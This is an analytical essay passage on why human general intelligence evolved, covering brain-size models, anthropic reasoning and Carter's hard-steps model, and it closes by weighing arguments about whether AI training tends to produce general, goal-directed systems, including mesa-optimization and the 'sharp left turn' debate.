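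Some of these points are weaker than they look. A useful trait can spread through a population without making the population grow. Human brains did evolve quickly compared with those of other mammals, but Du and colleagues calculated that ordinary selection could have enlarged them even faster. Rarity is also weak evidence, because an arbitrary process could explain any unique trait equally well. Unlike the peacock's tail, large brains are found in both sexes. Sexual selection can produce that, but only with the extra assumption that both sexes are choosy about mates.

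### A model that predicts brain size

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to go beyond correlations by building a model that predicts brain mass in kilograms. The model follows a female from birth as she uses a limited supply of energy to maintain her tissues and to grow her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. Skills help her obtain more energy, which she can use for further growth and eventually for offspring. Genes control how she divides the energy at each age, and González-Forero and Gardner looked for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant could out-reproduce.

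She obtains energy by solving four types of problem: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, or with a partner against two rivals. Leaving aside her mother's help, her chance of success is

competence / (competence + difficulty)

where competence rises with skill. Suppose competence and difficulty both start at 1, so she succeeds half the time. If every female's competence doubles, her success against nature rises to 2/3, because nature has not become harder. Against a rival it stays at 1/2, because the rival has improved as well. Everyone now has a bigger brain to feed and gets no more food from rivalry than before.

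In the model, arms races didn't produce stable, human-sized brains. When rivals became too capable, a female did better to stop investing in her brain and reproduce early, so brain size either cycled or collapsed. Cooperation also reduced brain size, because a female could rely on her partner's skills and invest less in her own.

The mix of problems that best matched modern humans was 60 percent individuals alone against nature, 30 percent partners together against nature, 10 percent pairs against other pairs, and almost none between individuals. It predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kg, very close to the real average for women. The percentages are shares of the problems faced, not how much each kind contributed to brain growth. When individuals faced only nature, and faced it alone, the predicted brains were as large as those of Neanderthals, which were bigger than ours. Adding cooperation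 reduced them to human size.

In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when ecological problems were hard and learning also stayed useful. Each new skill adds less than the one before, and this decline had to be gradual. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made it gradual, because a child surrounded by skilled adults always has something useful left to learn. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that this link is speculative because the model doesn't include culture, and that some predictions are sensitive to exactly how skill turns into reproduction.

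The ecological result also partly depends on how the researchers set up the model. They had no direct measurements for several quantities, such as how much energy it takes to learn a skill. They chose plausible values that made the model reproduce human growth well when all the problems were ecological, and added social problems afterward. This favored the ecological explanation. A fairer test would tune the model separately for each explanation and then compare the best versions.

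The model's most important assumption for the question of generality is that a female uses the same store of skill for foraging, cooperating and competing. The model can therefore show when selection would favor a larger store, but not whether selection would have produced a general ability or a collection of separate ones.

### Selection on eggs that enlarges the brain

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used the same model to follow evolution over time, starting with brains and bodies of australopithecine size. In this version, the chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed, and fertility depends only on the amount of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Direct selection therefore acts only on follicles.

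Brains grow anyway, because development links them to follicles. A mutation that directs more of a girl's energy to her brain leaves less for follicles early on. But the brain lets her learn more, the skills bring in more energy, and as an adult she can produce more follicles than she otherwise would have. In simplified form, the change in brain size is proportional to the sum, over all ages, of

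(genetic link between brain size and follicles at that age) × (selection on follicles at that age)

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the link is −1 at age 15 and +2 at age 30, and selection on follicles is 1 at age 15 and 0.8 at age 30, when fewer females are still alive. Multiplying link by selection at each age and adding the results gives −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, so brains evolve to be larger. If learning brings smaller returns and the link at 30 is only +1, the sum is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, and brains evolve to be smaller even though selection on follicles hasn't changed. In the full model, too, difficult ecological problems and lasting returns to learning enlarge the brain by changing these links. When González-Forero sets the links to zero, brain size doesn't evolve.

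González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a spandrel, meaning a by-product of selection for something else. The term is technically correct but easy to misread, because the brain is useful in the model. It obtains the energy that makes the follicles. By the same standard, a hawk's eyes would be a by-product in any model where only egg production counted directly. González-Forero also calculates total selection, which includes indirect effects, and finds that at the start it favored larger brains throughout life. Most people would probably describe this as selection favoring brains because they helped females reproduce.

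The assumption of constant survival also explains why the model has no direct selection on the brain. If a larger brain helped its owner escape leopards, selection would act on it directly. González-Forero says the model could include direct selection on cognitive ability, and claims only that such selection isn't necessary to reproduce the brain's expansion.

The starting point also matters. Under the conditions that otherwise produce a human brain, an ancestor that developed only a small body could evolve toward having no brain. The same ancestor evolved a larger brain when it faced only ecological problems. So when some of the problems were social, even the right pressures produced a large brain only from a suitable ancestor. This is the sort of dependence on history that Gould had in mind.

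González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model's predictions with fossils. The predicted final brain sizes fit well for six species of *Homo*, but some of the predicted paths to those sizes do not. The predicted brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles. The predicted brain of *Homo heidelbergensis*, a later species, reaches its final size within about 1.1 million years of the start, roughly a million years too early. The model also has early hominins getting most of their food cooperatively and later ones getting more of it alone, which seems to conflict with how chimpanzees forage. González-Forero acknowledges that the work offers a possible explanation for why the human brain evolved but doesn't establish that it is the actual one.

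### Children and apes on the same tests

If human evolution had only increased general ability, young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantity and causality, and included keeping track of a hidden object that moved. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and copying a demonstration of how to shake a reward out of a tube.

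The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but better than both ape species on most of the social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues saw no support for the idea that humans differ from apes in general intelligence. The results fit the cultural explanation better, since children who are unusually good at learning from people could acquire their other advantages later.

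The social tasks in this experiment involved human experimenters, which may have favored the human children. The physical tasks may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability, since other species also do surprisingly well on the battery. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys perform comparably to apes. Ravens do too. The chimpanzees were also about ten years old on average, so the children's matching them at two and a half could be a sign of greater general ability. The experiment is good evidence that human social skills develop early, but weaker evidence that humans and apes have equal general ability.

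### How culture multiplies ability

Cumulative culture could turn a small improvement in individuals into a very large one in what a population can do. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of its parents' skills and invents *n* new ones. The number of skills settles at

n / (1 − r)

With one invention per generation and 90 percent of skills passed on, the population ends up with 10 skills. Doubling the rate of invention gives it 20. Keeping the original rate but passing on 99 percent of skills gives it 100. Starting from 10 skills, the population would reach about 67 after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. An observer who saw only the skills might mistake this modest improvement in copying for a several-fold increase in individual intelligence.

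Real skills aren't independent, and nobody can master an unlimited number, but people can divide them up so that one makes boats and another treats wounds. Dornhaus attributes much of human success to the combination of cooperation, language and learning from others. The dates fit this explanation reasonably well. By Dornhaus's account, a fully human variety of tools and ornaments appeared only about 50,000 years ago, long after most of the growth in brain size. Other estimates go back as far as 250,000 years.

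Culture could also have enlarged brains. More shared knowledge makes learning more worthwhile, which favors better learners, who in turn preserve and add to the knowledge. Püschel and colleagues think the faster increase in brain size they found in later species fits such a feedback, but it would fit feedback with language or social life equally well.

### Was generality the target?

Under the ecological explanation, selection could have favored broad learning directly if hominins had to cope with many changing foods and habitats. If they instead faced the same few difficult tasks for a long time, specialized skills would have been enough, and any wider ability would have been a by-product.

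Social competition would have favored flexibility in dealing with others, because rivals change their tactics. The ability to do chemistry would be a side effect. General intelligence would be even more incidental under sexual selection, because mates might have preferred wit or storytelling, but in another lineage they might have preferred a physical trait such as antlers.

Under the cultural explanation, selection comes closest to favoring generality itself. A group's knowledge can change much faster than its genes, so selection can't prepare children for particular skills and would instead favor the ability to learn whatever the adults know. Even so, selection would have favored learning from others rather than solving new problems alone, and much of the breadth of human ability would belong to populations rather than to any one brain. This kind of selection also requires a species that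 already has skills worth copying, which may be why it has begun in so few lineages.

A combination of ecology and culture seems the most plausible of these explanations, though no single piece of evidence for it is strong. Difficult foraging makes larger brains useful, and shared knowledge explains why more learning remained beneficial in humans when it apparently stopped being so in other apes. If that is right, selection favored broad learning in our ancestors, but only under a combination of conditions that no other living lineage seems to have met.

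## What our own existence can and cannot show

However unusual those conditions were, they occurred on Earth, and selection without foresight produced a species that does science. The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since 1976 that this should make engineers confident of building machines with comparable intelligence. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and in his view human brains show the same about intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more briefly that evolution produced human intelligence without a miracle, so people can probably produce it too, before long.

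Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

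The first premise is secure, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how much better engineers are at searching than evolution, since engineers can plan and use theory, while evolution works through small random changes. The second premise is the biological one, and our own existence seems at first to prove it.

### The selection effect

Every civilization that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved there, whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't infer in any simple way from our own existence which of the two is true.

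In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. People could exist without sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it in bats and dolphins. Finding it is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because intelligence must have evolved on any planet where someone can look for it.

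Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and the disagreement matters a great deal here. Imagine that the universe is one of two worlds, which seem equally likely beforehand:

| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Civilizations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Share that arise as late in their planet's life as we did | 1% | 50% |
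| Number that arise that late | 1,000 | 5 |

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from a group of observers called the reference class. If that class consists of civilizations, each counted as one observer, a random civilization is certain to find that intelligence evolved on its planet in either world, so the odds stay even. Our late arrival then favors the hard world by 50 to 1.

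The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favors worlds with more observers. The easy world has 10,000 times as many civilizations, so it starts 10,000 to 1 ahead. Late arrival cuts that lead to 200 to 1 (1,000 civilizations against 5), but the easy world remains favored, so the same facts about Earth support opposite conclusions with and without this assumption.

Both assumptions have problems. The result of self-sampling depends on who belongs to the reference class. If it also includes animals as clever as crows, and every planet with life has some, then belonging to a civilization is much less surprising in the easy world than in the hard one, and self-sampling strongly favors the easy world too. The self-indication assumption can overwhelm almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000 in the hard world,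 and other evidence favors that world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. By the same reasoning, anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses the everyday example of whether your parents were using contraception when you were conceived. You exist either way, so by the reasoning above your existence is no evidence about whether they were. Most people would conclude that they probably weren't. Self-sampling also gives this sensible answer, because couples of both kinds exist and far more children come from those who don't use contraception. The two worlds in the table differ from this example because only one of them is real.

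The dispute is still open. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a third method, which multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from the population. A larger population raises the first chance and lowers the second, so a hypothesis isn't automatically favored for containing more observers. They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions that matter, provided the class is large enough for the question.

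### Origins outside our own line

For anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption, the useful evidence is whatever a civilization would not automatically find in its past. Clever animals outside our ancestry qualify, because people could still be here to ask the question even if crows and octopuses were all dull. The separate origins of ape-like problem solving are therefore evidence that it evolves readily, just as the separate origins of sonar are evidence that sonar does.

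If an evolutionary step has happened twice independently, it is very unlikely to be extremely hard, as *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) shows. If a step takes a trillion years on average, the chance that it happens a second time within 500 million years is about 0.05 percent.

However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that the clever lineages could all have benefited from a lucky trait inherited from a common ancestor. Even the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and people may have had some obscure feature that almost never evolves and that later made large brains possible. A crow's intelligence also may not be the kind that evolution can extend into general intelligence. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general reasoner by making it bigger.

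Shulman concludes that three possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm's nervous system onward, the worm's nervous system may have been a lucky one, or there may be a very hard step between the cleverest animals and people. We know of only one species that has taken that last step, but this is weak evidence that the step is very hard, since the first species with technology tends to prevent a second.

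### Hard steps and the time left over

The other evidence we can still use is timing, because intelligence could have evolved at any point while Earth was habitable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time it took to evolve was within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. If intelligence usually evolves much faster, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. Carter therefore thought that it usually takes far longer. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and the few exceptions would necessarily be planets where it evolved in time.

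Carter's model assumes that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Once the previous step is complete, each has a constant chance λ per unit of time. The probability density for the steps to happen at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂−t₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ−tₙ₋₁))

If the steps are hard enough, every exponential stays close to 1 throughout the habitable window T, and the whole expression is close to the constant λ₁λ₂…λₙ. Any set of dates in the right order is then about as likely as any other. This is the same as dropping *n* points at random onto a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and since no piece has an advantage over the others, each has an average length of

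T / (n + 1)

That includes the last piece, which is the time left over after intelligence appears.

The result does not depend on how hard the steps are. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of the locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If you hear only about the cases where all five locks open within the hour, those three each seem to take roughly a quarter of an hour. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average.

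Take a window of 5.5 billion years with 1 billion remaining. Setting 5.5 / (n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, so four or five hard steps fit best. Individual planets vary widely around the average. The chance that at least 1 billion years remain is (4.5 / 5.5)^n, because all *n* points must land in the first 4.5 billion years:

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance that at least 1 billion years remain |
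|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 15 | 0.34 | 5% |

A single hard step is also compatible with the data, since it would leave 1 billion years or less on 18 percent of successful planets. The data effectively rule out a hundred hard steps, which would leave 1 billion years or more on only about two successful planets in a billion.

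Carter at first assumed a window of 10 billion years, the expected lifetime of the Sun, and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. He suggested that these were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the evolution of the brain. Later climate models gave a shorter window, so he raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps came late. Suppose there were five and the last was human intelligence. The chance that any of the other four fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent. This is evidence against a long series of improbable changes between ape and human, but not against a single such change.

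### How hard were they?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's question and asked how long four transitions would take on average (the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence). Before considering the evidence, they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the few minutes a bacterium needs to divide to 10^19 years. On that assumption, there was an 18 percent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 percent chance of completing all four. After they accounted for the dates in the fossil record and the selection effect, that probability fell to 0.03 percent.

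That result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which lets average transition times range over 24 orders of magnitude. The dates make averages much below 100 million years unlikely, which leaves about 11 of those orders, nine of them above 10 billion years. The dates can't distinguish among those nine, so the conclusion of extreme rarity depends mostly on how far up the range extends. If no transition could take more than 10 billion years on average, there would be about a 50 percent probability that the chance is better than 1 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a cap unreasonable, because a transition might require a rare combination of many changes at once. They may be right, but nobody has shown that any of the four transitions did. They acknowledge that adopting the self-indication assumption would also reverse their conclusion.

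Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do use their model to make a risky prediction: something makes planets around red dwarf stars hostile to complex life. With *n* hard steps, the chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the time available, so a window ten times as long makes four steps 10,000 times as likely. Red dwarfs can last about a trillion years and are far more common than stars like the Sun. If their planets were as hospitable as Earth, almost all civilizations should orbit red dwarfs, but ours orbits the Sun.

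The first of the four transitions may have been easy. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. He finds odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, even after allowing for the selection effect. Brewer and colleagues maintain that life could still be rare despite an early start, and odds of 13 to 1 do leave room for that. Even if life does start quickly, any hard steps would have come later in Earth's history.

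### Waiting for the environment

Carter found it hard to think of a reason why intelligence would arrive late if it evolves easily. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and three colleagues propose one: there were no hard steps, and each transition could happen only once the environment allowed it. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. Earth reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of its history to date had passed. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but they too were probably impossible for the first half of Earth's history.

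Mills and colleagues must also explain why each transition seems to have happened only once. They suggest that later events may have hidden or prevented repeats. Plants and most algae can photosynthesize because one of their ancestors captured a bacterium more than a billion years ago. This capture seemed unique until biologists recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to complete a transition may also have crowded out later ones.

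The proposal weakens Carter's argument without refuting it, and Mills and colleagues claim no more than that. It assumes that the rise of oxygen was likely, which is uncertain. It also makes timing nearly useless for judging how likely human intelligence was to evolve. If the window for people opened 400 million years ago and has another billion years to run, we arrived 29 percent of the way through. A single hard step would happen that early 29 percent of the time, and an easy step that usually takes a few hundred million years would fit our arrival time just as well.

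Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They assumed that vertebrates could not colonize land until oxygen was high, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. They still found a more than 60 percent probability that the chance of success was below one in a trillion. But this test used the same enormous range of possible times, so it has the same weakness.

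The most direct reply comes from Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, which accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. If the delays after earlier steps add up to D, the last of *n* steps happens on average at

(n × T + D) / (n + 1)

If the window is 5.7 billion years long and humans arrived 80 percent of the way through, the original model gives four hard steps. Including delays that total 1.5 billion years reduces the number to between two and three. Watson suggests that oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and probably the complex cell were hard steps. Watson also counts human intelligence as one, because a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years.

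Telescopes may eventually help decide between these views. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should find almost no planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life. If Mills and colleagues are right, such atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. Even a clear result would be evidence mainly about the early steps, and would reveal little about how often animals become intelligent.

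More recently, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) put the difficulty close to where Carter first did. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, they object that the usual lists of hard steps leave out the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. The two have to arise together and stabilize each other, which Prokopenko and colleagues think happens only along a narrow path. They present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how rarely a lineage would find that path. If they are right about language, though, the hard step is one that appears only once in the record of clever animals.

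### Rerunning evolution and building AI

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more literal version of the feasibility argument, in which engineers evolve intelligence inside a computer. In 2012 they estimated the computing power this would take. They put the number of neurons alive at any moment at about 10^25, mostly in insects and other small animals, and calculated that simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how detailed the model of each neuron was. (The inputs they list multiply to about 10^34 at the low end, but this hardly matters in a range so wide.) The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16 FLOPS. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that pace it would take about a century to reach the bottom of the range.

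Engineers could avoid much of this work, because they could select for intelligence directly and wouldn't need to evolve immune systems or digestion. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the work by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. But if intelligence is very hard to evolve, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of Earths before one succeeded, so even this calculation depends on the second premise.

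*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* reported in 2021 that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that most research went into systems that learn from data. General-purpose models built that way now write software, prove new theorems and solve problems in most academic fields. Moravec and Chalmers have therefore turned out to be largely right that engineers can build broadly capable machines, and we no longer need to infer this from evolution.

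Their conclusion can be right even if the second premise is false. That premise and the third support an inference from what evolves easily to what engineers can easily build, but not the reverse. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people have achieved but that are hard to evolve. The success of AI does count against the idea that workable designs for intelligence are too rare for any search to find. But suppose someone in 2012 had given today's AI a 50 percent chance of existing by now if intelligence is easy to evolve, and a 25 percent chance if it is hard. Its arrival would then only double their odds that intelligence is easy to evolve. Today's models also learned largely from text that people wrote, so they aren't independent of the one known case of human-like intelligence.

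## Whether AI training converges on general, goal-directed systems

Engineers can build broadly capable AI, but that does not show that training tends to produce general, goal-directed systems when nobody designs them that way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argue that it does. They reason that general methods overcome more kinds of obstacle than narrow ones, so a process that optimizes hard for success at many tasks will eventually find general methods, as natural selection did in our ancestors. They also think that a system able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to behave as though it wants certain outcomes.

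### Why general methods might win

In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can plan a trip she has never made. Beth's advantage grows with the number of destinations. With 30 destinations, there are 870 one-way trips, and a driver relying on memory would have to learn each one.

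Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and they treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas a variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo could also learn chess and Atari video games. But in this example the training method was general, not the systems it produced. People had designed that method, and each trained system played only its own game.

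According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers toward an outcome and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. This is close to what this report calls agency. *The Road to Wanting* begins with a much simpler system, a thermostat, which keeps a house within a range of temperatures but would run the heater forever if its thermometer stuck at a low reading. Digger wasps are sometimes a little more flexible. A wasp leaves a dead cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspects the inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre repeatedly moved the cricket a few inches away, one wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again forty times in a row. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions.

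Yudkowsky and Soares infer that small amounts of learning and planning are useful long before an animal reaches human-level cognition, because otherwise the mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's. The mouse shows that a larger brain benefited its ancestors, but not that further increases would. Many lineages stopped at about that level, and others lost brain tissue when its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. In our line, selection seems to have favored broad learning only under an unusual combination of conditions. The hominid example therefore shows that optimization can find general methods, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

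### When learning to search is worthwhile

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an earlier version of the argument that is more precise about the conditions. They asked when training would produce a "mesa-optimizer", a network that itself runs a search, comparing possible actions or plans against some internal objective. They suggest that survival on the savanna did seem to benefit from a mesa-optimizer, while tic-tac-toe doesn't require one because a few simple rules give perfect play.

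They illustrate the difference with a simple model. Training has a fixed amount of optimization to spend, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in play. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different response. Training can tune the responses directly, which divides the effort N ways. Or it can spend f(x) on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. The total optimization behind each response is then

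(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and that a search procedure contributing 10 bits takes 600 bits to build:

| Kinds of situation | Bits per response, tuning only | Bits per response, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.4 |

Search becomes the better choice once there are more than 600 / 10 = 60 kinds of situation. P does not appear in that calculation, so doubling the training effort would leave the threshold at 60. Training needs enough effort to build the search procedure at all, but beyond that, the better choice depends on the variety of tasks, not on the strength of the optimization. If this is right, optimizing very hard for a few tasks should produce a very good specialist.

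The model assumes that situations have nothing in common. Real situations overlap, and one well-tuned habit can serve many of them, so tuning stays competitive for longer. A search procedure can also be narrow; a chess program, for example, can consider thousands of moves but do nothing except play chess.

Search can also store complicated behavior compactly, which Hubinger and colleagues give as a second reason to expect it. A short program that solves any maze may take less space than a list of every turn through one long maze. A training process that favors short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. Penalizing the time a network takes to answer would have the opposite effect, since looking up a stored answer is faster than searching for one.

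Training may not produce a search procedure even if one would be useful. It usually improves a network through small changes, so each stage on the way to a new design has to perform about as well as the last. If a search procedure brings no benefit until most of its parts are in place, training may never assemble it. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about small amounts of planning, if true, would answer this objection.

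In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a version of the argument based on scarce data. Developers can train a system directly for a task such as driving because examples are plentiful, but they can't easily do this for running a company, because there are few chief executives to learn from and their decisions depend on so much else. Ngo expected AI to learn such jobs by acquiring broad skills on data-rich tasks and applying them elsewhere. GPT-2, an early language model trained to predict the next word, had done well on several language tasks without specific training for them. Ngo's argument gives developers a reason to look for general methods, but not a reason to expect training to find them unprompted.

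### Evolution and gradient descent compared

Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, differs from natural selection in several ways that bear on whether it will find general methods:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, which guide how a brain grows and learns | The network's own parameters |
| Feedback at each step | Which animals left more offspring | How each parameter affects the error |
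| Cost of extra capacity | Food for every neuron, throughout life | Computing that developers pay for |
| Objective | Leaving descendants in one way of life | Whatever the developers choose, often predicting text about almost everything |

Natural selection shapes a brain's layout, starting state and learning rules, but never directly adjusts the adult brain. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that gradient descent, by contrast, is itself a learning rule. By that comparison, training a network is more like one animal's lifetime of learning than like the evolution of its species.

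The genome is also small. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. A genome is too small to list a response to every situation, which favors compact instructions for building a brain that can work out responses. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and note that ordinary deep learning lacks one.

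A network without the funnel can store a vast number of separate patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the language models of 2024 mostly did this, with fairly shallow patterns. Llama could perform only about 500 operations in sequence before outputting each piece of text. By August 2025, they thought the newest models were less shallow.

This difference weakens their analogy. They use the difference to argue that AI won't acquire human values, but it applies to general methods too. If evolution found general methods partly because the genome was too small for anything else, a process with a thousand times the space is under less pressure to find them. Some pressure remains, because gradient descent keeps some bias toward simple solutions and no network can store an answer to every possible question.

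Gradient descent does get far more information from each step. Buckman explains in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under some assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, so natural selection moves in the same direction that gradient descent would. Natural selection finds that direction much less efficiently. Finding by trial and error how each of a network's million parameters affects its error would take about a million runs. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, finds all million effects with roughly the computation of three runs. This lets training reach a good solution sooner, but it doesn't make the solution more general.

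AI training avoids one of the main obstacles that seem to have kept non-human lineages from evolving general intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy every day and delays maturity, and in many animals the benefits don't outweigh these drawbacks. Developers, however, set a network's size before training begins, and gradient descent doesn't shrink it when the extra parameters bring little benefit.

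The breadth of the objective probably matters most. A bat only has to succeed at a bat's way of life, whereas a language model has to predict text about law, chemistry, cooking and arguments between neighbors, so its training rewards breadth directly. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, this amounts to a very large N. Breadth also explains why years of intense optimization for board games produced superhuman players that could do nothing else. Generality in language models is therefore less surprising than generality in humans, and it's weaker evidence that optimization leads to generality regardless of the objective.

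### Pope's objection and the replies

Some writers have used human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many domains while the methods that kept it safe stop working. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that our ancestors' sudden progress had a cause that AI training doesn't share.

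Pope describes evolution as two processes running at very different speeds. Each animal learns throughout its life, then dies, and nearly everything it learned is lost. Only a slight change in the population's genes carries over. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of those updates began to accumulate. Even if only one in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. (The calculation treats one update to a brain as worth about as much as one generation of selection, which Pope considers conservative.)

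AI developers don't discard learning in this way. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than millions of small ones that they delete after each slight improvement to the design. Pope also mentions a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for an inner learning process as for the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. AI training therefore doesn't discard a vast amount of learning that an AI could start to keep.

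*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* argued in 2021 that the ancestors of chimpanzees faced little selection for developing technology because they had no culture in which knowledge could accumulate. AI models learn from human language from the start, so they can't make the same large gain later by acquiring culture.

Critics replied that AI could still go through something similar, because an AI that improves its successors' training or gathers new data for them is passing on what it has learned. Pope had already named both as ways AI progress could become very fast, and the first is under way at the leading labs. But Pope thinks neither would unlock as much unused capability as culture did, and that researchers should study them directly instead of by analogy to evolution.

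The disagreement is partly about whether the sudden jump in human ability is evidence that some general feature of optimization causes such jumps. If culture alone was enough to cause it, the jump was equally likely whether or not such a feature exists, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Critics could restore some of its value as evidence by showing that culture was not enough, for instance because the human brain first had to become much more general.

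Pope's argument is mainly about how suddenly AI will improve, and training could still produce general systems gradually. But it also bears on where generality comes from, because Pope attributes the breadth of human ability mostly to the growing range of things people could learn from one another, not to a small change in the brain. This fits the history of language models, whose abilities broadened as developers trained them on more human writing.

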